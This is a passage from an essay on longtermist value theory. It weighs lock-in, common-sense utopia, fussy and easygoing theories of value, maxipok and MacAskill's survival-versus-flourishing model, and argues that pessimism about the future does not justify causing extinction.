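Caplan's figure should not go straight into the break-even calculation, because it is the chance that a world totalitarian government both arises and lasts, while the calculation requires the chance of recovery once one exists. His estimate would mean that half of such governments last a thousand years if he put the chance of one arising at 10 per cent, but only a tenth if he put it at 50 per cent. A thousand years is also short for this argument, since humanity could suffer through all of them, recover, and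 still have nearly all of its future left.

80,000 Hours doesn't consider a permanent totalitarian state particularly likely, because its founders would face serious technical problems and resistance from both their own citizens and the rest of the world. MacAskill is more confident that some developments will have very lasting effects, and thinks that events this century will probably do a lot to determine how good the long-term future is. But the developments he has in mind include the spread of liberal institutions and the way people divide up distant stars, so his view doesn't imply that tyranny is likely.

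### Does anything last for ever?

Some writers use "lock-in" for conditions that need not be permanent. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, uses the word for features of the world that stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer. A tyranny that lasts five hundred years fits this definition but barely weakens the option-value argument.

*AGI and lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes the much stronger claim that with AGI it would be technically possible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly and to build institutions that would probably pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. MacAskill relies on their argument and adds that the constant upheaval of the past is weak evidence about the future, because history may be like a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably for a while but always ends up in one slot.

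Every tyranny so far has ended or changed, but this is weaker evidence against permanent rule than it seems, because every tyrant so far has been mortal and has ruled only part of the world. A better reason for doubt is that no one has built the technology that permanent rule needs. An AGI would have to understand a constitution, have no other goals, and apply it correctly for a million years to situations its drafters never imagined. Loading the original copy would help only if that copy could make sense of a world it had never seen, and it would probably have to rely on explanations from the systems it was supposed to check.

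Copies of Stalin in a Politburo might agree about communism and still have one another killed, because each would want to be in charge. An AGI whose only goal is to uphold a constitution would avoid this, as long as its designers got the goal right.

An ageless ruler could also change his mind. MacAskill accepts this, and his definition of lock-in includes states that people could leave. In the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course at any time but never do. A dictator who hears no criticism has little reason to reconsider. Over a million years, though, even a small chance of boredom or remorse could add up, unless he has altered his own mind to prevent either.

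In 1945 Jaspers accepted that people can't be enslaved for ever, but he called this a very distant comfort, like Plato's idea that everything possible will happen somewhere in infinite time. The option-value argument works only if recovery also comes early enough to leave a future worth having. If a tyranny lasted a hundred trillion years and collapsed when the last stars were burning out, its survivors would be free, but their future would be worth far less than the +0.5 in the sum.

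## A common-sense utopia that falls far short of the best

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future that hardly anyone would object to, which they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it at any time, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have many cultures and communities to choose from. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and nature has recovered. Animals and digital minds suffer very little.

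Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even this world could contain only a small fraction of the value humanity could have achieved. If they are right and the shortfall is permanent, a utopia could be an existential catastrophe. It would not follow that it is worse than extinction.

### What a happy world could be missing

The simplest way a common-sense utopia could fall far short of the best is by being too small. A galaxy of flourishing people might be billions of times more valuable than a society that stays in one solar system. The people in the small society wouldn't notice anything wrong, because having strangers living around distant stars wouldn't make their own lives better.

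A common-sense utopia could also treat digital minds badly without making them suffer. If people owned these minds, as they own software today, the minds might enjoy their work and still be much worse off than they could have been, and owning them might be wrong however they felt. If switching one off counts as a death, an enormous number could die. But giving them equal votes could also be dangerous, because they could multiply much faster than people and soon control most of how society is run. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important might regard that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

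Other mistakes could be just as hard for a society's own members to notice. A liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. It might create many nearly identical lives when variety matters, or settle the stars when it should have left them as a nature reserve.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which of these really are mistakes. They argue that there is often no safe choice, meaning one that would be great according to most reasonable moral views. This is convincing, but to show that the loss would be large, they also need a claim about how the different goods combine.

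### Ten factors at 0.7

Their suggestion is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Suppose there are ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, and a future scores 0.7 on all of them. Its value is then

0.7^10 ≈ 0.03.

If the ten factors were averaged instead of multiplied, the same future would be worth 0.7.

Multiplying the goods together makes sense if the value of each depends on the others. A world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a world of happy, varied drones who never decide anything for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future to a person's life. Someone who has money, friends and good physical health but is severely depressed has only one big problem, yet may be closer in wellbeing to the average person than to the happiest.

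They illustrate the idea with a toy model in which each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their figures fit a version with five factors, in which the average future is worth about 0.03 and a future better than 99.9 per cent of the others is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures are at least half as good as that one.

A future that scores 0.7 on each of ten factors has about 0.03 of the value of a perfect future, but the scale used so far gives a value of 1 to the best *feasible* future, at the 99.99th percentile. In a ten-factor version of the toy model, that future's factors multiply to only about 0.11. So a future with 0.7 on every factor is worth about a quarter of the best feasible one, and is better than more than 99 per cent of futures. The typical future in this version is worth less than a thousandth of the best feasible one.

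The toy model also assumes that the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably be more likely to get other things right too. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13 per cent of futures would be at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile. Great futures would still be in the minority, but they would be much more common than if the factors were independent.

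It is also hard to believe that a zero on one factor could make a whole future worthless. If a hundred billion wonderfully happy people were all alike, the factor for variety would be 0, and the model would give their world the same value as an empty one. In a more plausible version, lack of variety might remove at most half of a future's value, so the factor would run from 0.5 to 1. With five factors like that, the average product is about 0.24, so the model's pessimism depends a lot on how low the factors can go.

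### Why a product stops at zero

Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative number, however many factors there are. So a future that fails on every factor can be worth as little as extinction, but the fragility of value can't by itself make it worse.

It makes more sense to subtract the bad things in a future separately than to let the factors go below zero. Two factors at −0.5 multiply to +0.25, so adding a second horror to a bad world could make its value positive. If the goods in a future multiply to 0.03 and its suffering subtracts 0.05, the future is worth −0.02. If the goods had multiplied to 0.3, the same suffering would have left it at 0.25. Fragility therefore matters indirectly, because a future that has lost most of its goods has less good to outweigh whatever is bad in it.

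Some of the mistakes on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list could give a future negative value, but for reasons that the product leaves out. Future people might allow some suffering out of respect for autonomy, and suffering might matter more than they think. Or the future might consist mainly of digital minds that run for an hour, enjoy themselves and stop. On a critical-level theory with a level of 2, a mind whose whole life is worth 0.01 contributes −1.99, so a trillion such lives would be much worse than none. The people in common-sense utopia would easily exceed that level if their lives are long.

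The same check applies to Yudkowsky's essay "Value is Fragile" (2009). He argues that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain almost nothing of worth, and that losing just one important value could be enough to cause this. For example, a powerful mind with all our values except boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. In another example, a mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. "In Praise of Boredom", a companion post, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities.

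A civilisation that makes discoveries without being conscious is worth about zero, like the other unconscious civilisations. A future that repeats one wonderful experience might disappoint almost everyone, but a hedonist would put it far above zero because the experience is wonderful every time. Losing sympathy is more dangerous, since minds without it might torture others. The torture would then make the future worse than extinction, but the lack of sympathy would not make a world negative if there were nobody to hurt.

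Yudkowsky's argument also gives little reason to think that common-sense utopia is nearly worthless. He worries about a powerful mind that pursues an incomplete set of goals as far as it can. The people in the utopia have ordinary human values, and if life became repetitive they would get bored and do something else.

### The utopia for certain, or a long shot

Writing for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a truly best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction in a few hundred years. Most people would presumably take the utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill say their own intuitions strongly favour it too, but conclude that these intuitions are wrong.

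The gamble is better only if the utopia is worth less than 0.1, and whether it is depends on how hard a theory of value is to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory "fussy" if it implies that very few of the futures humanity might reach, perhaps under 1 per cent, achieve at least half the value of the best feasible one. They assume that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. The more of those futures a theory counts as meeting that threshold, the more "easygoing" it is.

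On a linear theory, such as the total view, twice as many equally good lives are twice as valuable, without limit. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The paper's figures imply roughly 10^22 star systems, so a utopia around one star would be worth about 10^−22 as much as the best future. Even a 0.001 per cent chance of the best future would be around 10^17 times as good as that utopia.

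On a linear theory, people would have to use all those stars in nearly the best possible way, because size alone wouldn't be enough. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill think he was exaggerating, but they suspect that the best uses of a given amount of matter and energy are far better than almost all others. They mention a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though this is rather weak evidence about the best use of a galaxy.

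Many people will take the 0.001 per cent gamble as a reason to reject linear theories. The alternative is a bounded theory, on which value can't exceed some maximum. Suppose that x star systems full of happy people are worth

x ÷ (x + 0.25).

One star system is worth 0.8, ten are worth about 0.98, and 10^22 are worth almost exactly 1. The utopia is then better than any gamble with less than an 80 per cent chance of the best future.

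But this works only if the limit applies to what humanity adds. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe already contains an enormous number of alien civilisations, humanity can move only slightly along the curve. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight, so twice as many good lives would again add almost twice as much value. Tarsney and Thomas similarly found that the average view behaves like a critical-level theory once the background population is large enough.

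Even a limit on humanity's own contribution doesn't guarantee an easygoing theory, because it matters when we subtract the bad things. There are two options:

- Apply the formula to the good and the bad separately, then subtract. If 10^22 star systems are flourishing and one is full of misery, the good is worth about 1 and the bad about 0.8, so the total is only 0.2. A single happy star system with no misery would be worth 0.8.
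- Subtract the bad from the good, then apply the formula. A million happy galaxies and a million miserable ones cancel out, giving 0, the same as extinction. Add one common-sense utopia and the total jumps to 0.8.

With separate formulas, a universe could be worse than extinction even if nearly everyone in it were happy. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, and each miserable star system subtracts 0.8 from the total, two of them among the 10^22 would bring it to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

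Subtracting first produces an easygoing theory, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find its sudden jump implausible. They also point out that such a theory may favour extinction if it has an upper limit on value but no meaningful lower one. In one example, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 and the worst feasible future is worth −10,000. If those were the only two possibilities, extinction would be better than taking the chance whenever the worst future had a probability above about 1 in 12,500. So the theory that rates the utopia most highly could also favour extinction at unusually low levels of risk.

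They conclude by elimination that most plausible theories are fussy, but each theory they keep also has strange implications. Someone who finds the 0.001 per cent gamble more absurd than the jump from 0 to 0.8 can reasonably keep the easygoing theory.

Averaging the theories doesn't settle the matter either. In the example with the worst feasible future at −10,000, the utopia is worth 0.8 on two theories and 0.0001 on the third, which is linear. If each theory is equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.53, so the utopia easily beats the 10 per cent gamble. But this method sets the value of the best feasible future at 1 on every theory, which is arbitrary. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to give the linear theory less than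 a billionth of its previous weight in everyday choices, which seems absurd.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest a psychological reason to distrust our preference for the utopia. People often think their lives would be almost perfect if they got one particular thing, and want something else once they have it. We may be making the same mistake about whole societies. But someone who always wants more might also be dissatisfied with the best feasible future, so we can't infer from this habit how far the utopia falls short of the best.

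### Does a good society owe anything to the best one?

Moorhouse has warned that a future can score close to zero and still be full of joy. If common-sense utopia lasted for a billion years and people lived for a hundred, it would contain about 10^18 happy lives, ten million times the number of human lives so far. The linear theory's near-zero score for their world would not make any of those people less happy.

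Some people will say that the utopia is missing nothing, because everyone in it is doing very well and the people who might have lived around other stars don't exist, so nobody has wronged them. If this argument rests on the view that adding happy people is neutral, it also implies that the happiness of the utopia's future inhabitants, who don't exist yet either, wouldn't make it better than extinction. Someone who thinks the utopia is much better than an empty world but loses nothing by being small needs a bounded theory or something like it.

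The claim that a good society has no *duty* to become the best one is easier to defend. A person can be a good parent without being the best parent they could be, and a society might likewise be entitled to stop at a hundred billion happy people. This could be true no matter how far the utopia falls short of the best possible society.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises MacAskill for treating all possible experiences as a map that somebody could measure and score. It argues that people discover what is valuable by working out in their own lives what is worth caring about. The essay is aimed at another of his ideas, "saturationism", but the objection also applies to scoring the utopia at 10^−22 or 0.8, because either score requires knowing in advance what the best things are.

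This objection may strengthen the case for taking the utopia. Its people are free and their science is still advancing, so they might discover what they are missing and pursue it. Even on a linear theory, a utopia with a 20 per cent chance of eventually becoming the best feasible future would be better than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of that future. The utopia's score is close to zero only if it is very unlikely to change.

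### How likely is a disappointing future?

A 2020 essay on the EA Forum argued that disappointing futures might matter about as much as existential catastrophes. It defined a disappointing future as one in which civilisation survives and avoids dystopia but never achieves its potential. In the main example, about ten billion people live on Earth indefinitely. They are rich by today's standards and somewhat happier than we are, but they never settle other planets or do anything about the suffering of wild animals.

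The author asked members of an effective altruism Facebook group how likely such outcomes were, and twelve replied. On average, they gave humanity a 19 per cent chance of achieving its potential and a 39 per cent chance of a disappointing future, which leaves 42 per cent for existential catastrophe. The median chance of success was only 8 per cent. Answers to every question ranged from 0.1 per cent or less to 90 per cent or more. With so few replies and so much disagreement, the survey is better evidence that these people took disappointing futures seriously than of how likely such futures are.

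The essay assumes that in its main example, the total suffering of wild animals outweighs people's total enjoyment. This doesn't make that future worse than extinction, because most of those animals would still be there if humans died out. But if people took wild animals to thousands of other planets, and those animals' lives were mostly bad, settling the galaxy could be worse than extinction even if every human settler was happy.

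### What people say about losing a good future

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether the quality of the future affects how bad people think extinction would be. They adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. They asked people to rank the outcomes and then say which difference was bigger, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or that between 80 per cent and everybody dying. People who think extinction is bad mainly because of the deaths should choose the first difference, while those who care more about losing the whole future should choose the second, which Schubert and his colleagues describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

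The researchers tried several versions of the question on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and two versions on 196 Oxford students. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked "no catastrophe" as the best outcome and extinction as the worst.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
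| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Humanity reaches a utopia if it survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

By contrast, among people who work on or care most about existential risk, 24 of the 28 who answered the basic version and gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad without being told about a utopia.

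Not all of the utopia version's large effect was due to the quality of the future, because it also reminded people that the future would be long, which had a large effect by itself. A fairer comparison is with the reminder version, from which the increase was from 50 to 77 per cent in Britain and from 39 to 67 per cent in the United States. Even this increase may overstate the effect of quality, because the utopia version also guaranteed that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, while people who saw the reminder were told only that it could.

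In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, people expected the future to be about as good as the present.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this work. In two American samples and one Chinese one, 66 to 70 per cent said that extinction within a hundred years would be bad, compared with 78 per cent of the Americans in 2019. Another 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The 2019 question offered only "bad" and "not bad", so the lower figures need not mean that people have become less worried.

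None of the five studies by Coleman and colleagues repeated the utopia version, and no independent team seems to have done so. The 2019 experiments also didn't include a version in which survivors go on to a mediocre or miserable future. They show that people mind extinction more when it deprives humanity of a wonderful future, but they don't show how bad a future would have to be before people preferred extinction.

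## Preventing extinction or improving survival: the choice of priorities

Longtermists, who give priority to how our actions affect the far future, can try to make extinction less likely or to make the future better if humanity survives. Which they should choose depends partly on how good they expect survival to be. They have a strong reason to prevent extinction if they think most likely futures are very good, but a weaker one if they think many are worse than nothing.

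### Maxipok and the world government

Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok. Survival alone doesn't make an outcome OK, because a permanent tyranny can also be an existential catastrophe. But the rule treats all outcomes that avoid catastrophe alike, so a future worth 0.6 and one worth 0.9 both count as OK.

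Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a hypothetical case in which prioritising extinction prevention goes wrong. Advanced bioweapons have made it possible for small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

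If the future would be worth v without the world government, the two options are worth

0.99 × v without it, and 1 × 0.95v = 0.95v with it.

Forming the government therefore loses 0.04v and would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were above 5 per cent. Under maxipok, the government should be formed anyway, because a 5 per cent loss isn't drastic enough to count as a catastrophe.

People alive at the time might still reasonably want the government. In a population of eight billion, a 1 per cent risk of extinction means an expected 80 million deaths. That number is tiny compared with the whole future, but it matters a lot to the people who might die. We can't determine how much risk they should bear for later generations by comparing totals.

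### Are futures all or nothing?

Following Maxipok would rarely be a mistake if nearly every possible future were either excellent or worthless. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy and examines several arguments for it.

Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations would gradually approach the best track once they were good enough, as a planet's gravity captures whatever comes close. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change his mind. A more careful version of Bostrom's idea relies on people's selfish wants being fairly easy to satisfy. Someone who owned a galaxy would soon run out of things to buy for himself, so even a weak wish to do good might decide how he used the rest. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as a collector's wish for ever more star systems. People can also be wrong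 about what is good, and might fill their galaxies with temples to their god.

Bounded theories of value could also support Dichotomy. If one happy star system is already close to the maximum value, most futures in which humanity survives may be too. But badness doesn't seem to level off in the same way. Suppose the solar system is about to fill with beings in agony, and a machine would either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the hell ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the machine is worth using only when the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. (The paper puts the condition at below 10 per cent, which seems to be a slip.) Anyone who would want odds close to these thinks that a bigger hell is much worse. So bad futures could vary enormously in value, even if good ones are all about equally good.

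Dichotomy could also be true if the best way of using matter and energy were thousands of times better than any other likely way. A future would then be superb if people found that use and nearly worthless if they didn't. Forethought warns against arguing for this view on the grounds that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. That fact tells us little about what people will do with matter, just as the rarity of working cars among possible heaps of metal doesn't mean that General Motors will fail to build one.

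One way to gauge how much better the best possible experience could be is to consider a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by years of neutral existence. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so if you prefer the ten years, you presumably don't think the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times better than the best you have had. But our preferences may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel, and Forethought leaves the question open.

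Even if the best use of resources is that much better than the others, different groups may control different parts of space. If people who find the best use hold 30 per cent of the stars, the future is worth about 0.3 of the maximum, and if they hold 31 per cent, it is worth about 0.31. Forethought thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first division of space could be permanent. A small change in that division would then have a lasting effect without preventing or causing a catastrophe.

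A defender of maxipok could drop Dichotomy and say that the effects of everything except extinction eventually wash out. But this supports a narrower rule, to preserve some civilisation that began with humans. That rule would be satisfied even if AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilisation. Forethought also thinks that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

So maxipok sometimes gives the wrong answer, as Bostrom accepted from the start when he called it "at best" a rule of thumb. We should therefore compare it with other rules that people could follow. Forethought wants longtermists to work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. Its examples include the rights of digital minds and the government of space. A change of a thousandth is much harder to recognise than a deadly pandemic, and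 rival countries can agree not to destroy the world without agreeing on what values should shape it. But a reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, points out that people don't agree on how to reduce existential risk either. Some want to slow AI down, while others want careful developers to keep going so that reckless ones don't catch up.

Maxipok still seems a sensible rule for someone who works on pandemics. It is a poor one for someone designing a world government.

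### 0.72 against 0.02

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses a simple model to argue that improving the future could add more value than preventing extinction. In the model, the expected value of the future is S × F, where S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without extinction or another outcome worth about zero, and F is the average value of the future if it does.

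His illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which give the future an expected value of 0.08. Removing all the risk to survival would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as making survival certain.

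In general, the gain from perfecting the future is S × (1 − F) and the gain from perfecting survival is F × (1 − S), so the first is larger whenever S is above F. This is why MacAskill says, in a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, that his argument about scale requires only that the risk this century be below 90 per cent, although it gets much weaker as the risk rises.

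The result depends heavily on F, and so on the theory of value. Someone with an easygoing theory might value common-sense utopia at 0.8 and expect a future about that good. If S is also 0.8, raising either S or F to 1 gains 0.16. If F is 0.9 instead, raising S to 1 gains 0.18, while raising F to 1 gains only 0.08. So a person can accept MacAskill's algebra and still give priority to preventing extinction.

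MacAskill adds that a world that needs saving is probably a worse world than average. For example, suppose that we are equally likely to live in a careful world, with a 2 per cent risk of extinction and a future worth 0.15, or in a careless one, with a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 0.05. The average risk is 20 per cent, as before, but removing it gains only

0.5 × (0.02 × 0.15 + 0.38 × 0.05) = 0.011,

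because most of the rescues happen in the careless world. That is about half of the 0.02 in the simple sum.

These figures don't measure how much anyone could achieve. Cutting the risk from 20 to 18 per cent would gain 0.002, and so would raising F from 10 to 10.25 per cent. The second change seems harder to achieve, even though it looks smaller, because we know roughly how to screen orders for dangerous DNA, but nobody knows how to make the next billion years a fortieth better. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work have similar priority.

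### How likely do bad futures have to be?

MacAskill's sum uses an average for all the futures in which humanity survives, and some of those could be below zero. Suppose that good futures are worth +0.3 and bad ones −0.2, and that b is the chance of a bad one if humanity survives. Survival is then worth

(1 − b) × 0.3 − b × 0.2 = 0.3 − 0.5b,

which is positive until b exceeds 60 per cent. As in the case of a permanent tyranny, the limit depends heavily on how bad the bad futures are, and at −1 it falls to 23 per cent.

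Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that reducing the risk of extinction has positive expected value. They expect our descendants to share the values that people today would hold after careful thought, and to have the technology to act on them. Many people want others to be happy, and very few want to fill the universe with misery. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also give reasons that should appeal to people who care most about suffering. If humans died out, another species might settle space and treat its victims worse than humans would. The universe may already contain a lot of suffering that our descendants could relieve. Much of the work that prevents extinction also prevents smaller disasters and encourages countries to cooperate.

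In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), Jacy Reese Anthis replies that longtermists have been too quick to assume that humanity's expansion will be highly valuable. One of his worries is that most of the feeling may be done by beings without power. Factory farming shows how much harm this can do. Someone who predicted in 1921 that people's sympathies would widen would have been right in many ways, but would have missed an enormous increase in the suffering that humans cause. This suffering came from the demand for cheap meat, though hardly anyone wanted animals to suffer.

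This weakens the argument from good intentions, because future people could harm digital minds in the same way for cheap labor. Brauner has said he doesn't think this argument is very strong by itself. His point about other species doesn't fully make up for that weakness, since it applies only if such a species exists or would evolve, and would be worse than us.

Some of the disagreement is about values rather than predictions. Arrhenius's Very Repugnant Conclusion is an example. Suppose one world has ten billion people at +100, while another has 100 billion people in torment at −100 and twelve trillion people at +1. The total view ranks the second world higher because its total is 2 trillion and the first world's is 1 trillion. People who can't accept this may conclude that happiness never makes up for extreme suffering. A single life of torment could then make an otherwise wonderful future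 worse than extinction, much as one life at −1 did on the view that good lives are neutral. That implication is hard to accept, but if the view is right, the good intentions Brauner and Grosse-Holz point to don't guarantee a future better than extinction.

### Not knowing the sign

*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025), which has not been peer-reviewed, argues that we may have no idea whether the far future will be good or bad. Political experts do little better than chance at predicting events five years ahead, and climate and population forecasts rarely extend beyond about a century. But longtermists assume in their estimates that life will be good on average for between 100 million and ten billion years.

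In the strong form of Kruus's view, we know nothing about the value of the far future. Every utopia then has an equally likely dystopian counterpart that cancels it out, so the expected value of the far future is zero. Preventing extinction would still save the people alive now, but it would not have the enormous extra value that longtermists assign to it.

To test how much counting future people matters, Kruus uses an earlier estimate in which a $250 billion programme against biological disasters cuts the risk by 1 per cent of its current level, and extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 years of human life. He compares the programme's cost per year of life saved with the roughly $100 that the best global health charities need. If only the eight billion people alive now count, at 50 years each, the loss falls to 4 × 10^11 years, and in his figures the programme saves years of life more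 cheaply than the charities on only one of six estimates.

In the weak form, where we know a little, Kruus calculates that the programme would beat the charities on most of the estimates if the chance of a mostly good future were 50.1 per cent. If correct, this would make the case for preventing extinction very robust, but the calculation seems to contain a mistake, because his cost table matches his formula only if the programme cuts the risk by 99 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

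With the right figure, the chance of a good future, p, has to be much higher. If the mostly good futures are all equally likely, and so are the mostly bad ones, the expected gain from survival is (p − 0.5) × 10^16 good years of life, after subtracting the bad ones. The fourth most favourable of the six estimates then gives a cost of $31.25 ÷ (p − 0.5) per year of life, which is below $100 only if p is above about 81 per cent. If we know nothing at all, the programme costs more per year of life than the charities on every estimate, and its lowest cost is about $3,100.

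The required probability falls further if the future is larger. Kruus finds that if 10^24 lives are still to come, a chance of 50.00000001 per cent is enough to give the future an astronomical expected value. But nobody's judgement about the next billion years is that precise, and almost any new consideration could push such an estimate below 50 per cent.

The claim that every utopia is exactly as likely as its opposite seems too strong, though. People usually try to improve their own lives and rarely try to worsen them, which gives us some reason to expect good lives more often than bad ones. Kruus replies that this is little evidence about animals or digital minds, and that evolution has often favoured unpleasant feelings. These are good reasons to be much less confident than most longtermists have been, but not to consider the two outcomes equally likely.

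### The debate week of March 2025

From 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the EA Forum debated whether the next person or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by raising the value of futures in which we survive. They voted by placing their picture on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and those who explained their votes in the thread were spread along most of it. One voted one step short of complete disagreement, another's vote shifted between 14 and 29 per cent agreement because of a software bug, another agreed fairly strongly, and one wrote, "I genuinely have no idea."

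Some of the disagreement was about what the question meant. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, defined extinction as the end of intelligent life that began on Earth. If AI systems killed every human and then lived good lives, that wouldn't count as extinction. Much of the work on AI safety therefore counted as improving the future, even when its purpose was to stop AI from killing everyone. One voter found this definition so far from the ordinary meaning that he ignored it.

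The definition also hid a disagreement about which outcomes are worse than extinction. In a comment on the announcement, Ryan Greenblatt ranked a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals as worse than the end of all life on Earth, because aliens might use the stars after life on Earth ended and might share more of our values. If there are no aliens, he ranked the takeover as better.

In *Discussion Thread*, run by Tremlett (2025), supporters of preventing extinction mostly argued on practical grounds. Several thought that improving good futures might matter more but would be much harder. Tremlett pointed out that the futures people wanted a century ago often look bad today, so he was uneasy about shaping the future beyond ensuring there is one. He also thought that more moral outlooks support preventing extinction than support any other plan for the far future.

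On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that people already have reasons to worry about extinction, but few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another participant warned that the future could be very bad if we treat digital minds as we now treat livestock. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the choice was less useful than it looked, because much work affects both survival and the quality of what follows.

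One post collected under *Existential Choices Debate Week* objected to holding the debate at all. It argued that few projects fall clearly on one side, and that publicly discussing how to trade extinction against other losses would alienate people who might otherwise help. The first point is a fair criticism of the question, but donors still have to choose between projects with rather different aims, such as better vaccines and research on the legal status of digital minds.

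### Why this doesn't justify causing extinction

In the debate thread, John Salter wrote that, on its present course, the far future seemed bad on average, so preventing extinction only multiplied the harm. Greg Colbourn asked why, in that case, people shouldn't work to *increase* the risk of extinction. Salter answered that it would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not killing people.

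Even if a future would be worse than extinction, the rule against killing is enough to forbid causing extinction to prevent it. Causing extinction would mean killing about eight billion people, nearly all of whom want to go on living. They don't lose their right to life because their descendants might be miserable. A doctor who is certain that a couple's future children would suffer terribly may warn the couple, but she may not kill them to stop them from having children. MacAskill ranks futures by how good they are, but he doesn't claim that people should maximise the good by any means.

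Someone who judges actions only by their results also has strong reasons not to try to bring about extinction. Take the earlier figures of +0.3 for a good future and −0.2 for a bad one, and suppose that a pessimist puts the chance of a bad future at 65 per cent. She then values survival at −0.025. If the true chance is 55 per cent, survival is worth +0.025. Nobody can estimate the chance of a bad future over the next million years to within ten percentage points, and extinction would remove any chance of finding out that she was wrong.

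She should also doubt her own reasoning. Acting on it would mean committing the worst crime in history based on a guess, against the judgement of almost everyone else. An attempt to kill everyone would probably fail, and it could easily bring about the kind of future she was trying to prevent. A war or an engineered plague might leave survivors in a poorer and more brutal world, and frightened people might accept a tyranny they would otherwise have resisted.

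Improving the future is a much better way to act on her belief. In her example, shifting five percentage points from bad futures to good ones raises the value of survival by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. This brings it up to zero, which by her figures does as much good as extinction would, without killing anyone. Any further improvement does more. This work is also worth doing if she is wrong about the odds, because the same shift adds 0.025 whether survival is good or bad on average.

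Michael St Jules suggested that people who share Salter's view could do something more modest and try to persuade others not to work on preventing extinction. That is permissible, since it breaks no rule against lying or killing, but it ignores the people alive now. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million of them, and most measures against a plague that could kill everyone would also help against one that could kill a million. A pessimist can support those measures for the same reasons as anyone else, and spend her own career trying to stop anyone from building minds that suffer.
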